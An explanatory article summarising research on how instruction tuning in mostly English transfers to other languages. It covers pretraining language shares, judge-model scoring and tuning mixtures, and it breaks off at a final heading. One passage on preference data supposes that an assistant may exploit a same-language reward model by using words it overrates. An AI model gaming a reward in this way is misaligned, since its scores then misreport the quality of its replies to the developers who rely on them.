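# Cross-lingual transfer of instruction following from mostly English tuning data

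## What is cross-lingual transfer of instruction following, and how is it measured?

Cross-lingual transfer of instruction following occurs when training a language model on requests and answers in one language, nearly always English, improves its ability to carry out requests in another. For example, a chat assistant trained on thousands of sample requests with good answers, mostly in English, will often respond sensibly to a request in Portuguese or Russian even if the samples included neither language. This matters commercially because good samples are expensive to collect in hundreds of languages. It is also relevant to the more general question of what this kind of training teaches a model.

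### From predicting text to following instructions

Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting its internal weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and many styles of writing, but developers have not yet trained it to respond helpfully to requests. Given the line "How to keep a dog hydrated?", it may well continue with more questions of the same sort, as a list on a web page would.

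Instruction tuning changes this by continuing the training on pairs of instructions and good responses. The dog question is a sample of the tuning data used in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (Shaham, Herzig and colleagues, 2024). A suitable response to pair with it would be "Leave a bowl of fresh water where the dog can reach it, and refill it daily." Tuning sets can be very small next to pretraining data, and the one in this study held 4,640 pairs.

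Suppose a tester gives the tuned model the prompt "Escreva um e-mail curto pedindo ao meu vizinho que abaixe a música" (write a short email asking my neighbour to turn the music down). If every tuning pair was in English, Portuguese is a zero-shot language for this model, meaning one absent from the tuning data. A usable email in Portuguese would suggest transfer, but the tester needs to compare it with the base model's email. If the base model's is just as good, the English tuning contributed nothing. A more demanding comparison is with a model tuned on Portuguese translations of the same pairs, which shows how much of the benefit of Portuguese tuning the English pairs provided. Shaham and colleagues ran both comparisons and based their main score on the second.

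### Other languages in "English" pretraining data

How surprising the Portuguese email is depends on the base model's pretraining data. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 and much of the early research used, is the usual example of an English-centric model, meaning one pretrained overwhelmingly on English text. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich, 2023) reproduces the developers' breakdown of Llama 2's pretraining data by language. English accounts for 89.70% of the documents. Another 8.38% has no identified language, partly because it is program code. German is the largest of the remaining languages at 0.17%, just ahead of French and Swedish, and Portuguese has 0.09%.

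These small shares still amount to billions of tokens. Llama 2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, so German's 0.17% share is 3.4 billion, the length of well over ten thousand German novels. The same arithmetic gives about 1.8 billion tokens for Portuguese. These figures are estimates, because the breakdown counts documents and German documents may be longer or shorter than average, but the order of magnitude should be right.

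Even a language missing from the breakdown may be present in the data. Arabic and Hebrew are not listed, and *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) infers that each makes up less than 0.005% of the data, the cutoff for the list. Since 0.005% of 2 trillion tokens is 100 million, the data could contain almost 100 million tokens of each language.

Developers include some of this text deliberately. For example, the Wikipedia portion of the first Llama's data covered 20 languages (*Data Mixture Inference*, 2024). Much of the rest gets in by accident. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language classifier over six collections that developers had used as English text, and estimated that each held between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. One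 of the six, C4, had already been automatically filtered to keep only English. They also read 200 of the flagged lines from each collection. Most were in other languages, and a few paired a foreign word or sentence with its English translation, but in one collection about a quarter were English.

Even small amounts of non-English text in pretraining data appear to matter. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested English models on dozens of languages, including RoBERTa, a model from 2019. RoBERTa's accuracy at identifying parts of speech rose with the amount of text in the language that had slipped into its pretraining data (rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 for its two sizes). Similarity to English was a weaker predictor. Showing that the stray text caused the higher accuracy would require retraining the model on purely English text, which they consider close to impossible at this scale. They conclude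 that such models are not performing zero-shot transfer when people use them in other languages. In research on instruction tuning, "zero-shot" means only that the language is absent from the tuning pairs, and the pretraining data usually included some text in that language.

In multilingual pretraining, by contrast, developers deliberately include large amounts of text in other languages. Google's PaLM 2, the model Shaham and colleagues used in their experiments, was pretrained on hundreds of languages. The exact mixture is not public, but *All Languages Matter* (2023) gives a rough guess of 30% non-English, extrapolating from 22% for the model's predecessor. The developers of Apertus, an openly documented model, drew on FineWeb-2, a collection of non-English web text. According to *Apertus* (2025), the most common languages in that collection are Russian (13.3% of documents), Chinese (12.7%)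 and German (9.4%), and the developers kept only the best tenth or third of the documents in 20 languages that they class as high-resource, meaning rich in available text.

Most widely used open models fall between these and Llama 2, and their developers rarely publish the proportions. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated them by having each base model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and identifying the language of each passage. This method assumes that a model's unprompted output resembles its training data.

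| Share of text (%) | English | Chinese | German | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (a general crawl of the web) | 43.0 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 (as its developers reported) | 89.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (estimate) | 92.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 3 (estimate) | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 (estimate) | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

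For Llama 2, where the true proportions are known, the method ranked the languages in roughly the right order (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two model sizes). This tests the percentages only loosely, so the table is better for broad contrasts than for exact figures. Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a far smaller estimated share of English than Llama 3.1, but nearly all the difference is Chinese and all other languages together make up under 4%, so a "multilingual" mix can still consist mostly of two languages.

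The label "low-resource", for a language with little text in the pretraining data, is used just as loosely. Kew and colleagues class German as high-resource for Llama 2 at 0.17% of the pretraining data. *All Languages Matter* cites German's 1.47% share of the data for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, as a reason to doubt that a widely spoken language is high-resource for a given model. Whether a language counts as low-resource depends on the total amount of data and on the shares of the other languages.

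### Scoring the replies

Test prompts in this field are mostly translations. Shaham and colleagues used Google Translate to put 617 English instructions into 11 languages, and Kew and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, translate 300. Because every language gets the same questions, a gap between English and Finnish scores cannot come from harder questions in Finnish. But the wording suffers. Kew and colleagues noticed that "bullet points" was translated literally into Hindi, and that formal and masculine forms predominated in languages that mark them. For *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) had native or fluent speakers correct the translations. This fixes the phrasing but doesn't change the subject matter, and some of their prompts ask for the rules of sports popular in the United States. Translated test sets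 also leave out questions that a Brazilian would ask but an American would not.

A task such as writing an email to a neighbour has no single right answer, so researchers generally give the prompt and the replies to another language model, called a judge model, to rate. In Shaham and colleagues' version, the judge compares two replies to the same prompt, one from the model under test and one from the model tuned on the language of the prompt. It compares them twice, in opposite orders, because the order can sway its choice. A reply wins if the judge picks it both times. If the choice changes with the order, the result is a tie, even though the replies may not be equally good. The score is the average result for the model under test over all prompts, as a percentage, with a win counting as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

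If an English-tuned model wins 30 of 100 Portuguese prompts against a Portuguese-tuned model, ties 20 and loses 50, its score is (30 × 1 + 20 × 0.5 + 50 × 0) / 100, or 40%. A score of 50% would mean parity with the comparison model. A score of 40% could also come from 80 ties and 20 losses, which most users would call nearly equal. The comparison model also changes with the language, so a model that scores 45% in Hebrew and 40% in Spanish isn't necessarily better at Hebrew, because the Hebrew comparison model may be worse. To guard against weak comparison models, Shaham and colleagues had native speakers of four languages grade a sample of those models' replies, and the grades were good.

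The procedure's reliability depends on the judge. Shaham and colleagues had two native speakers per language make the same kind of choice on 50 prompts and counted how often the judge, a large version of PaLM 2, agreed with them, giving half credit where only one side called a tie. Agreement was 79.5% in English, 77% in Spanish, 76.5% in Russian and 75% in Hebrew, compared with about 50% for a judge choosing at random. The annotators agreed with one another 85% of the time in English, 80% in Spanish, 79% in Russian and 82% in Hebrew. So in Spanish and Russian the judge agreed with the annotators nearly as often as they agreed with each other, while in Hebrew its agreement rate was 7 points lower than theirs. With 50 prompts per language, differences of this size could be due to chance, but Chirkova and Nikoulina also found lower agreement outside English, using a different judge and partly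 different languages.

Chirkova and Nikoulina's study shows how such errors can distort a result. They tuned one copy of Llama 2 on about 15,000 English pairs and another on 1,000. GPT-3.5 and human readers then graded each reply from 0 to 2 on six criteria, including helpfulness, fluency and factual accuracy, rather than comparing replies with each other. For helpfulness outside English, the humans gave the first copy an average of 1.35 and the second 0.94. GPT-3.5 gave them 1.72 and 1.52, which halves the gap. Chirkova and Nikoulina attribute the inflated 1.52 to the second copy's much longer answers, which GPT-3.5 is known to prefer. On fluency, GPT-3.5 was harsher than the humans. Both model judges date from 2023 and far stronger models have since replaced them, so these numbers are a better guide to which errors to look for than to how large they are now.

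Another weakness is specific to multilingual tests. Shaham and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that judges often overlook a reply in the wrong language, even when instructed not to. An English-tuned model that answers the Portuguese request with an excellent English email may therefore score very well. Researchers correct for this in different ways, so their scores are not comparable. Kew and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to grade helpfulness from 1 to 6 and gave any reply in the wrong language a 1. Chirkova and Nikoulina left such replies out of the other criteria and reported the language separately. A model that answers half the Portuguese prompts perfectly in Portuguese and the other half perfectly in English would average 3.5 out of 6 under the first rule. Under the second, it would get full marks for helpfulness and half marks for language. Neither rule is clearly right. Shaham and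 colleagues point out that an English answer to a French question can still help the person who asked, while dropping wrong-language replies may leave an easier set of prompts.

Language consistency, the share of replies in the language that the user used or asked for, is thus measured separately. Researchers usually measure it with a language identifier, a small classifier that labels a text as, for example, Portuguese or Icelandic. This is quick and fairly accurate on clean prose, but it doesn't test whether a reply makes sense. Kew and colleagues found that Llama 2's replies in its low-resource languages passed this check but were mostly nonsense on closer reading. Identifiers are also less reliable on short or noisy text, and a single label per reply hides a switch of language halfway through. Shaham and colleagues instead checked 240 replies by hand and found that all but one were in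 the language of the prompt.

A short program can check whether a reply follows some instructions without a judge, such as giving exactly five options, staying under 100 words, or formatting the answer as a web page. Chirkova and Nikoulina added such conditions to ordinary requests and recorded how often the model met them separately from how helpful the reply was. Later benchmarks apply similar automatic checks in many languages. These checks don't favor long answers, and anyone can repeat them. But counting five options doesn't show whether they are any good, and some conditions don't carry over to other languages. Hindi and Chinese have no capital letters, so a rule about capitals is meaningless in them. Chinese also puts no spaces between words, so a word limit needs a new definition.

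## Does tuning on English alone teach a model to follow instructions in other languages?

Tuning on English alone mostly does teach a model to follow instructions in other languages. Models tuned on English examples can follow requests in Spanish, Russian or Hebrew far better than before tuning, though usually less well than they follow English ones. OpenAI noticed this with InstructGPT, before anyone had a good way to measure it. InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 tuned on about 13,000 prompts with answers by hired contractors, and then on the contractors' rankings of the model's own replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that over 96% of the data was in English, but the model could still follow some instructions in other languages.

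Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. The original GPT-3 continued with three more story requests in French, as if the prompt had come from a list of writing exercises. InstructGPT wrote the story, in French. They chose this prompt to illustrate the behavior and didn't count how often it worked, though they noticed that the model often answered in English instead. The test also wasn't strictly zero-shot, because about 4% of the 13,000 tuning prompts, or roughly 500, were not in English, and some of those could have been in French. The result interested them because people can't supervise a model on every task it will perform, and they wouldn't have to if instruction following carried over to situations that the trainers never covered.

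### Choosing answers in languages seen only in pretraining

Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, tested the effect systematically on two multilingual base models, BLOOM (46 languages, up to 176 billion parameters) and mT5 (101 languages, up to 13 billion). They tuned copies of both on P3, an English collection of standard language tasks, such as summarization and question answering, rewritten as instructions. They then tested the models in many languages on kinds of task not included in P3, such as choosing the more plausible continuation of a story. They took the option to which a model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so the models didn't have to write anything.

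English tuning improved BLOOM's score on sentence completion in several languages by over 50%. Its accuracy before tuning was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so a relative gain of that size implies roughly 75% afterwards. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute the low starting point to their prompts, which they had not optimized and which contained no worked examples. Some of the gain may therefore come from the tuned model recognizing the task rather than understanding the languages better.

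In these tests, the material was in another language but the instructions were in English. BLOOMZ is a version of BLOOM tuned on tasks in 46 languages, always with English instructions. On XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy dropped from 53.0% to 40.4% when humans translated the instructions, and guessing would give 33%. On two story-completion tests, accuracy fell by less than 3 points with machine-translated instructions. So a model can handle Spanish text under an English instruction but, at least on some tasks, do much worse when the instruction is also in Spanish.

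BLOOMZ also improved on XNLI in languages that nobody had deliberately included in its pretraining or tuning data, such as Thai. BLOOM's pretraining data probably contained about 20 million Thai tokens by accident. The improvement did not extend to longer writing. Most of the tuning tasks had very short answers, and the models' scores on translation and summarization jumped early in tuning and then declined. When completing programs, BLOOMZ wrote 70% fewer characters than BLOOM.

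*Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models* (2025) reports similar results for small models that classify text rather than write it. On three multilingual tests, tuning on English alone achieved 98.6%, 95.1% and 96.0% of the performance of tuning on 25 languages. These ratios overstate how well English-only tuning works, because guessing also earns points. If the 25-language model scored 70% on a test with two options per question, random guessing would score about 50%, or 71% of that model's performance.

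### Tuning on one language at a time

Shaham and colleagues tested open-ended requests instead of multiple choice. They tuned 12 copies of PaLM 2-S, a smaller member of the PaLM 2 family, on the same 4,640 pairs, each copy in a different language. Each copy then answered the 617 test instructions in the other 11 languages. The judge model compared these replies with those of the copy tuned on the test language, so 50% again means parity.

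English tuning gave the best average, and Italian and Spanish also scored consistently well. Hindi gave the worst average, yet the Hindi-tuned model scored over 30% in 9 of the 11 other languages. Since a tie counts as half a win, a score of 30% means that its reply was at least as good as the other model's on between 30% and 60% of requests. That is clearly worse than tuning on the language being tested, but the model produced these replies in languages such as Italian and Arabic after being tuned only on Hindi.

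Shaham and colleagues also compared the tuned models with the untuned PaLM 2-S and found that tuning on any one of the 12 languages greatly improved replies across the others.

English may rank first partly because the English-tuned model learned from the cleanest text. The tuning pairs were originally in English, and Google Translate produced the other 11 versions. Using translations also makes the test easier, because a comparison model tuned on pairs written by Finnish speakers might be harder to match than one tuned on translations into Finnish.

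Neither the amount of pretraining data nor similarity between languages explained well why some languages transfer better than others. Excluding English, the number of documents a language had in PaLM 2's pretraining data was only weakly correlated (0.22) with how well tuning on that language worked in other languages. In a second experiment with seven Slavic languages, tuning on Croatian or Czech helped Russian more than tuning on Serbian did, although only Serbian shares the Cyrillic alphabet with Russian. Slovak and Czech speakers largely understand each other, yet Slovak was the least useful of the six other languages to tune on for Czech. The Slavic results cover only one model and one language family, but they suggest that what the model learns from tuning isn't closely tied to the vocabulary or spelling of the tuning language.

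### English-tuned Llama 2 in French, Portuguese and Russian

PaLM 2 had seen a great deal of non-English text in pretraining. Chirkova and Nikoulina asked whether English tuning also works on Llama 2, which had seen little. Their main model was the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 tuned on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 English requests and answers written by volunteers at the company Databricks. They then changed one element at a time:

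- the tuning data, to LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully selected English pairs, or to Dolly plus machine translations of it into French, Portuguese and Russian
- the base model, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, or to TowerBase, which is that same model after further pretraining on a balanced mix of 10 languages
- the method, from full tuning, which updates all of the model's weights, to LoRA, which freezes them and trains a small set of added ones

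Fluent readers graded each model's replies to 30 prompts per language from 0 to 2. The "other" columns average French, Portuguese and Russian.

| Base model | Tuning data | Method | Helpfulness, English | Helpfulness, other | Right language, other | Fluency, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Dolly | Full | 1.77 | 1.35 | 1.87 | 1.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Dolly | LoRA | 1.70 | 1.14 | 1.87 | 1.76 |
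| Llama 2 13B | LIMA | Full | 1.60 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Llama 2 13B | Dolly + translations | Full | 1.79 | 1.09 | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | Full | 1.87 | 1.19 | 1.71 | 1.88 |
| TowerBase 7B | Dolly | Full | 1.80 | 1.24 | 1.89 | 1.94 |
| TowerBase 7B | Dolly + translations | Full | 1.57 | 1.20 | 1.92 | 1.78 |

The main model's replies outside English were nearly always in the right language and read well, but they were less helpful. Chirkova and Nikoulina attribute much of the gap to factual errors. Some replies were too obvious to be useful. For example, when asked in Russian how to install a window blind, the model advised following the instructions that came with it. It made more calculation errors outside English and was worse at finding rhymes and rewriting sentences, although it could still list synonyms. Of the three languages, the model was least fluent in Russian, where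 it occasionally made up words.

The rows with translated data allow the more demanding comparison described earlier, with a model tuned on the test languages themselves. Adding translations made replies in the right language slightly more common but didn't make replies more helpful. For the 13B model, average helpfulness outside English fell from 1.35 to 1.09. Each of these averages rests on at most 90 replies, and the drop was smaller (1.72 to 1.57) when GPT-3.5 graded replies to more prompts. English-only tuning therefore produced replies at least as helpful here as English plus translations, though the translations came from a freely available system and probably contained errors.

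The size of the tuning set mattered much more. LIMA was built to show that 1,000 good examples are enough for English, and the English scores roughly support that claim. But helpfulness fell to 0.94 outside English, and to 0.68 in Russian. The helpfulness grades exclude replies in the wrong language, so those replies can't explain the drop. Many of the remaining replies were incoherent.

To rule out LIMA's content as the cause, Chirkova and Nikoulina repeated the experiment with a reduced version of Dolly and got similar results. They attribute the results to the number of examples. But all their models trained for the same number of steps, so those with small tuning sets were trained on each example many more times. Stopping earlier might have preserved more of their ability in other languages.

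### The learning rate, LoRA and added constraints

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes a model's weights. Chirkova and Nikoulina trained every configuration at three rates and compared the results with automatic checks of the reply's language, spelling and relevance. For full tuning on Dolly, the middle rate (0.00001) worked well in all four languages. At a tenth of that rate, replies in some languages were off topic because the model had not learned enough. At ten times that rate, the model overfitted to English, so more replies came out in English or mixed languages midway, and spelling got worse.

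A high learning rate may have this effect because every example in an English tuning set is both a helpful answer and a piece of English text. A model can fit the data better by becoming more helpful, and also by becoming more inclined to produce English words whatever the prompt. Nothing in the data penalizes it for getting worse at French. With a low learning rate, the model can learn to answer while its weights stay close to the ones that produced good French. A higher rate moves them further away. Chirkova and Nikoulina did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the LIMA results, where the model overfitted at all three rates.

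English tests don't reveal the damage. The LIMA-tuned model looked nearly as good as the others in English, so a developer who chose its settings using only English scores would have had little reason to suspect a problem in Russian. The learning rate may also explain some of the disagreement over how often English-tuned models reply in English.

LoRA didn't protect the other languages in this experiment, even though it leaves the original weights untouched. Replies were in the right language just as often as with full tuning, but their helpfulness outside English was 1.14 instead of 1.35, while in English it barely changed. LoRA used its own best learning rate, 0.0001, so the difference isn't simply due to a badly chosen rate. However, the sweep covered only three rates, and the experiment used only one base model.

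Chirkova and Nikoulina also tested the main model on requests with an added condition, such as answering in simple words or listing a given number of options. It met the condition 65% of the time in Russian and 62% in English. It rarely met some conditions in either language. For example, it began each point with an arrow in only 7% of English and 14% of Russian replies, and capitalized every first letter in 7% of both. Formatting the answer as a web page was the clearest failure of transfer, at 57% in English and 14% in Russian. When asked to answer in a third language, the model did so 79% of the time if the request was in Russian but only 47% if it was in English. Some of these percentages are rough because they come from about a dozen prompts. This model's trouble with extra conditions seems to be mostly a general weakness rather than one specific to other languages.

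### Does pretraining have to be multilingual?

The two 2024 studies appear to disagree about the role of multilingual pretraining. Shaham and colleagues suggest that PaLM 2's multilingual pretraining is why their models almost always answered in the language of the prompt, unlike the Llama models in earlier work. Chirkova and Nikoulina reply that transfer works even when every stage of training centers on English, if the tuning set is large enough and the learning rate is suitable.

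TowerBase is the most direct evidence, because it differs from the 7B Llama 2 only in its extra multilingual pretraining. After the same English tuning, TowerBase scored 1.89 for replying in the right language, compared with 1.71 for Llama 2, and its fluency was slightly higher. Its helpfulness score was 1.24, compared with 1.19, a negligible difference with so few replies. The 13B Llama 2, which had no extra pretraining, scored 1.35 for helpfulness. Going by these numbers, a developer who wanted more helpful French would have gained more from a larger English-centric model than from a multilingual 7B model.

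But Llama 2's pretraining data included some text in all three test languages, so these results show only that a small share of a huge dataset can be enough, not that a model could follow instructions in a language missing from its pretraining. Chirkova and Nikoulina expect transfer to be harder in languages with less data than the three they tested. The classifier study above attributes its results to multilingual pretraining, but it varied only the number of languages in tuning, so it can't separate the effects of deliberate and accidental multilingual pretraining.

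Multilingual pretraining might also reduce the amount of tuning data needed. PaLM 2 transferred well after tuning on 4,640 examples, whereas Llama 2 did badly after 1,000 and well after 15,000. The models and tuning sets both differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Tuning TowerBase on LIMA would have been a good test, but the readers did not grade that configuration.

### English-only tuning on newer models

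Experiments from 2026 use stronger base models than Llama 2 and PaLM 2, which both date from 2023, but they test narrower tasks. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) tuned base versions of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on either step-by-step grade-school math or API calling. In API calling, the model must turn a user's request into a correctly formatted command for another program. They tested the models in English, Spanish, Japanese, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

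Tuning on almost any single language, including English, improved accuracy in all of the languages. In one respect, this is stronger evidence than the earlier studies provide, because it doesn't depend on a judge model. A math answer is either right or wrong, and an API call counted as correct only if the API name and every argument matched exactly. The test also used different APIs from the tuning data. Dhaliwal and colleagues don't recommend English-only tuning, because adding a second language usually improved accuracy further. Neither task measures how well the models write open-ended text, such as an email in Swahili.

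Tuning on a narrow task in English can also make a model worse at that task in other languages. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes models tuned on English data to detect hate speech and to rewrite toxic text. When the instructions were in English but the text was in other languages, the fully tuned model did worse on classification than it had before this tuning. A version tuned on only 1,000 examples from each dataset transferred better, with gains across several kinds of task.

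The Llama 2 experiments differed in how adding examples changed the training, which may explain why the larger tuning set did better there. Chirkova and Nikoulina used the same number of training steps for Dolly and LIMA, and Dolly covers many kinds of request, so its extra examples meant more variety and less repetition. In the hate-speech experiment, more examples probably meant more training on the same few English tasks. Both results are compatible with the idea that transfer suffers when training pushes a model too far toward a narrow set of English text, though nobody has tested the two explanations against each other.

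### Do English preference data transfer too?

Companies usually follow instruction tuning with a stage that uses human preferences, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. People compare replies to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict these choices by scoring each reply. In the standard version, if two replies score a and b, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Developers can then use the scores to improve the assistant through reinforcement learning, which adjusts its weights so that its replies score higher, or through best-of-n, which doesn't change the weights but samples several replies and returns the one with the highest score.

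Because human comparisons are expensive to collect in every language, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (*Reuse Your Rewards*, 2024) tested whether a reward model trained in one language can improve an assistant in another. They used summarization in six languages and open-ended dialogue in three. Human raters preferred the improved model's output to the original's in up to about 70% of cases, where 50% would mean no improvement. For summarization with best-of-n, a judge model preferred the improved output 58.8% of the time on average across all 30 pairs of different languages. Machine-translating the preference data and training a new reward model in the target language did slightly worse, at 57.5%. English was most often the best source language, perhaps because its human ratings were better or more plentiful.

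In most of these experiments, the model had already been instruction-tuned in the target language, so only the preference stage used data from another language. Wu and colleagues also tried replacing the instruction-tuning data with machine translations from another language. Quality dropped substantially, mainly because the translated data had a different style (news articles rather than how-to guides, for example). The drop was much smaller when the styles matched or when they used reinforcement learning. They did not test a model whose instruction-tuning and preference data were both entirely in untranslated English. All their languages were fairly well resourced, and their method relies on good English answers remaining good in translation, which is less likely for questions that depend on local culture.

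Their most surprising finding is that a reward model from another language sometimes produced a better assistant than one from the same language. They suspect that a same-language reward model is easier to exploit. For example, a Spanish reward model might have learned to overrate replies containing certain Spanish words. An assistant writing Spanish could raise its score by using those words, but an English reward model wouldn't have learned to reward them. The direct evidence for this is thin. A formula based only on which words appear in a text explained 65% of the variation in the reward models' scores in their own language, compared with 63% in other languages.

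*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports on judge models trained to evaluate replies in English, Spanish or Basque and tested in the other two languages. Training in a different language was consistently better than no training, but training in the test language was better still. Most of the transfer was from high-resource to lower-resource languages. These results don't necessarily conflict with what Wu and colleagues found, since the most accurate judge isn't always the best one to train against. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a reward model's accuracy in predicting human ratings in another language was only weakly related to how much it improved the assistant in that language.

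## How much does adding other languages to the tuning data help?

Adding other languages usually helps, and a small amount brings most of the benefit. In several experiments, a few dozen to a few hundred non-English examples made a clear difference, even in languages that those examples didn't cover. Some researchers saw the gains stop at the third or fourth language, while others saw them continue to ten or more. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in experimental setup.

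### Replacing English examples or adding to them

Suppose a developer has 1,000 English instruction-response pairs and wants to know whether Spanish data would help. The developer could use substitution, replacing 100 of the English pairs with Spanish ones so the total stays at 1,000, or augmentation, adding Spanish pairs to the full English set.

If Spanish pairs replace some of the English ones and the model gets worse at English, the cause could be the missing English pairs rather than the new Spanish ones. Each further language also leaves fewer pairs for the others, which could cancel out any benefit from the extra variety.

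Augmentation avoids these problems but makes the tuning set larger. If the developer doubles the set by adding 1,000 Spanish pairs and keeps the same number of passes through the data, the model also trains for twice as many steps. If its Russian then improves, the cause could be the Spanish data or the longer training.

Pairs written by Spanish speakers would bring new topics as well as a new language. Researchers often avoid this by using parallel data, meaning the same examples translated into several languages. A Spanish translation of an existing pair gives the model no new request to learn from, but under augmentation it still lengthens training.

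### Forty examples in eleven languages

Shaham and colleagues tuned PaLM 2-S on mixtures in which they replaced some English pairs with the same pairs in 11 other languages. Each mixture contained all 4,640 pairs exactly once, so the content stayed the same. The smallest replacement was 40 pairs, about 1% of the data, or three to four pairs per language. This raised scores in those languages substantially and produced most of the improvement they found with any mixture. English scores fell as the number of English pairs shrank.

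At the other extreme, they divided the 4,640 pairs evenly among the 12 languages, about 390 each. In 8 of the 12 languages, the model tuned on this mix did about as well as, or better than, a model tuned on 4,640 pairs in that language alone.

Shaham and colleagues then repeated the experiment with half of the languages left out of tuning. The mixtures contained English, Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili, and the tests included Czech, Estonian, Hebrew, Hindi, Spanish and Chinese. Replacing 1% of the English pairs with pairs in the other five tuning languages again improved the replies, even in the six languages missing from tuning. The model can't have learned any Hebrew from a handful of Finnish and Arabic examples. These models also almost always replied in the language of the prompt even after English-only tuning, so the improvement didn't come simply from answering in English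 less often. The replies themselves must have become better, though it isn't clear in what way.

One experiment tested how many languages are needed by starting with one and adding up to five more, in three different orders. The total amount of tuning data stayed the same and was split equally among the languages. The average score in the six languages left out of tuning rose until the tuning data covered three or four languages. It was almost 50% by then, and 50% would mean parity with a model tuned on the test language. The fifth and sixth languages brought no visible gain.

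Adding a second language can help even when neither language is English. With the 12 languages split into random pairs, models tuned on both languages in a pair did better on the other ten than models tuned on either language alone.

The total number of pairs was fixed, so each language had 1,160 pairs in the four-language mix and about 770 in the six-language mix. The plateau therefore has two possible explanations. Adding languages may have stopped helping, or it may have helped just enough to make up for having fewer examples of each language. The result doesn't show that a fifth language is useless to a developer who can add it without removing other data.

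### More languages or more non-English examples?

Kew and colleagues also used substitution, but with English-centric models. They began with 3,200 English conversations between volunteers, some of whom played an AI assistant. They replaced 200 of these with Spanish conversations, then another 200 with Russian ones, then did the same with German, Chinese and French, until 31% of the data was non-English. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on each mixture.

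Helpfulness rose sharply when Spanish was added to the English tuning data, in languages with a high or medium amount of Llama 2 pretraining data. It leveled off once the tuning data also included Russian, and adding the test language itself after that made no substantial difference. English scores stayed the same throughout, and scores in low-resource languages stayed low.

In this series, every new language also raises the share of non-English data, so either could explain the gains. Kew and colleagues found that helpfulness kept rising when they spread a fixed 400 non-English conversations over more languages, and that it improved less when they added non-English conversations without adding languages. To check whether the new conversations had helped by covering new topics, they replaced them with translations of the original English ones and got similar results. The number of languages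 therefore seems to matter in its own right.

However, much of the gain in helpfulness may come from the model switching to the right language rather than from better content. Any reply in the wrong language automatically got the lowest score, and the English-tuned Llama 2 often answered in English. The results on other tasks fit this explanation. The gains were also large for rewriting sentences in simpler words, but small for finding an answer in a passage, and absent on two tests with a fixed set of answers, where the language of the reply doesn't matter.

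Kew and colleagues conclude that good transfer requires tuning on at least two languages. But Chirkova and Nikoulina's 13B Llama 2, tuned on English, nearly always replied in the right language. The results may differ because Kew's English-only baseline was weak, which would leave more room for a second language to help. Each of Kew's models trained for 2,000 steps with a batch size of 64, or about 40 passes through the 3,200 conversations if each conversation fills one sequence. Chirkova and Nikoulina found that models overfit to English after many passes through a small English set. Kew's models also used LoRA with a tenth of the learning rate that worked best for LoRA in Chirkova and Nikoulina's experiments, so they may instead have learned too little.

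The pattern held for three other English-centric base models. Llama 2 70B was much better in most languages and typically leveled off at two tuning languages rather than three. Llama 3 8B behaved similarly. Falcon 7B improved in a few major languages and remained poor in most of the others, but it was already good at French after English-only tuning.

### Comparing data mixtures at equal cost

A developer with a fixed training budget may care more about how to spend it than about the number of languages. *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways of supporting several languages. The training data was Alpaca, a set of 52,000 English instructions with model-written answers, and machine translations of it into eight other languages. Two of the methods used all nine sets in full, either to tune a separate model for each language or to tune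 one model for all of them. The other two tuned one model for all the languages on only 52,000 examples, either the English set or a random sample from the nine sets combined. Each of these took about a ninth as much training as either of the first two.

The small multilingual sample was clearly better than English alone. English-tuned models got reasonable scores in Spanish and French but very low ones in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese, with one exception for Chinese. Models tuned on the mixed sample did far better across the test languages and sometimes matched a model tuned only on the test language, even though they were tuned on fewer distinct instructions. A random sample of that size should contain only about two-thirds of the original 52,000 requests, since some would appear in several languages and others in none. As in Kew's experiments, though, replies in the wrong language got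 the minimum score, here zero.

Tuning on all nine full sets was slightly better still in the languages they covered, but tuning on the small sample was better in Bengali and Norwegian, which were not in the tuning data. Chen and colleagues take this as a warning against overfitting to the tuning languages.

The tuning method also mattered. With LoRA, English-tuned versions of BLOOM did much worse in Bengali and Norwegian than versions tuned on several languages, but with full tuning they did about as well or better. This comparison is weak evidence, because the Norwegian scores were low throughout and each test had only 50 prompts. Still, it too suggests that the benefit of extra languages depends on how well English-only tuning works.

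### Tuning on up to 52 languages

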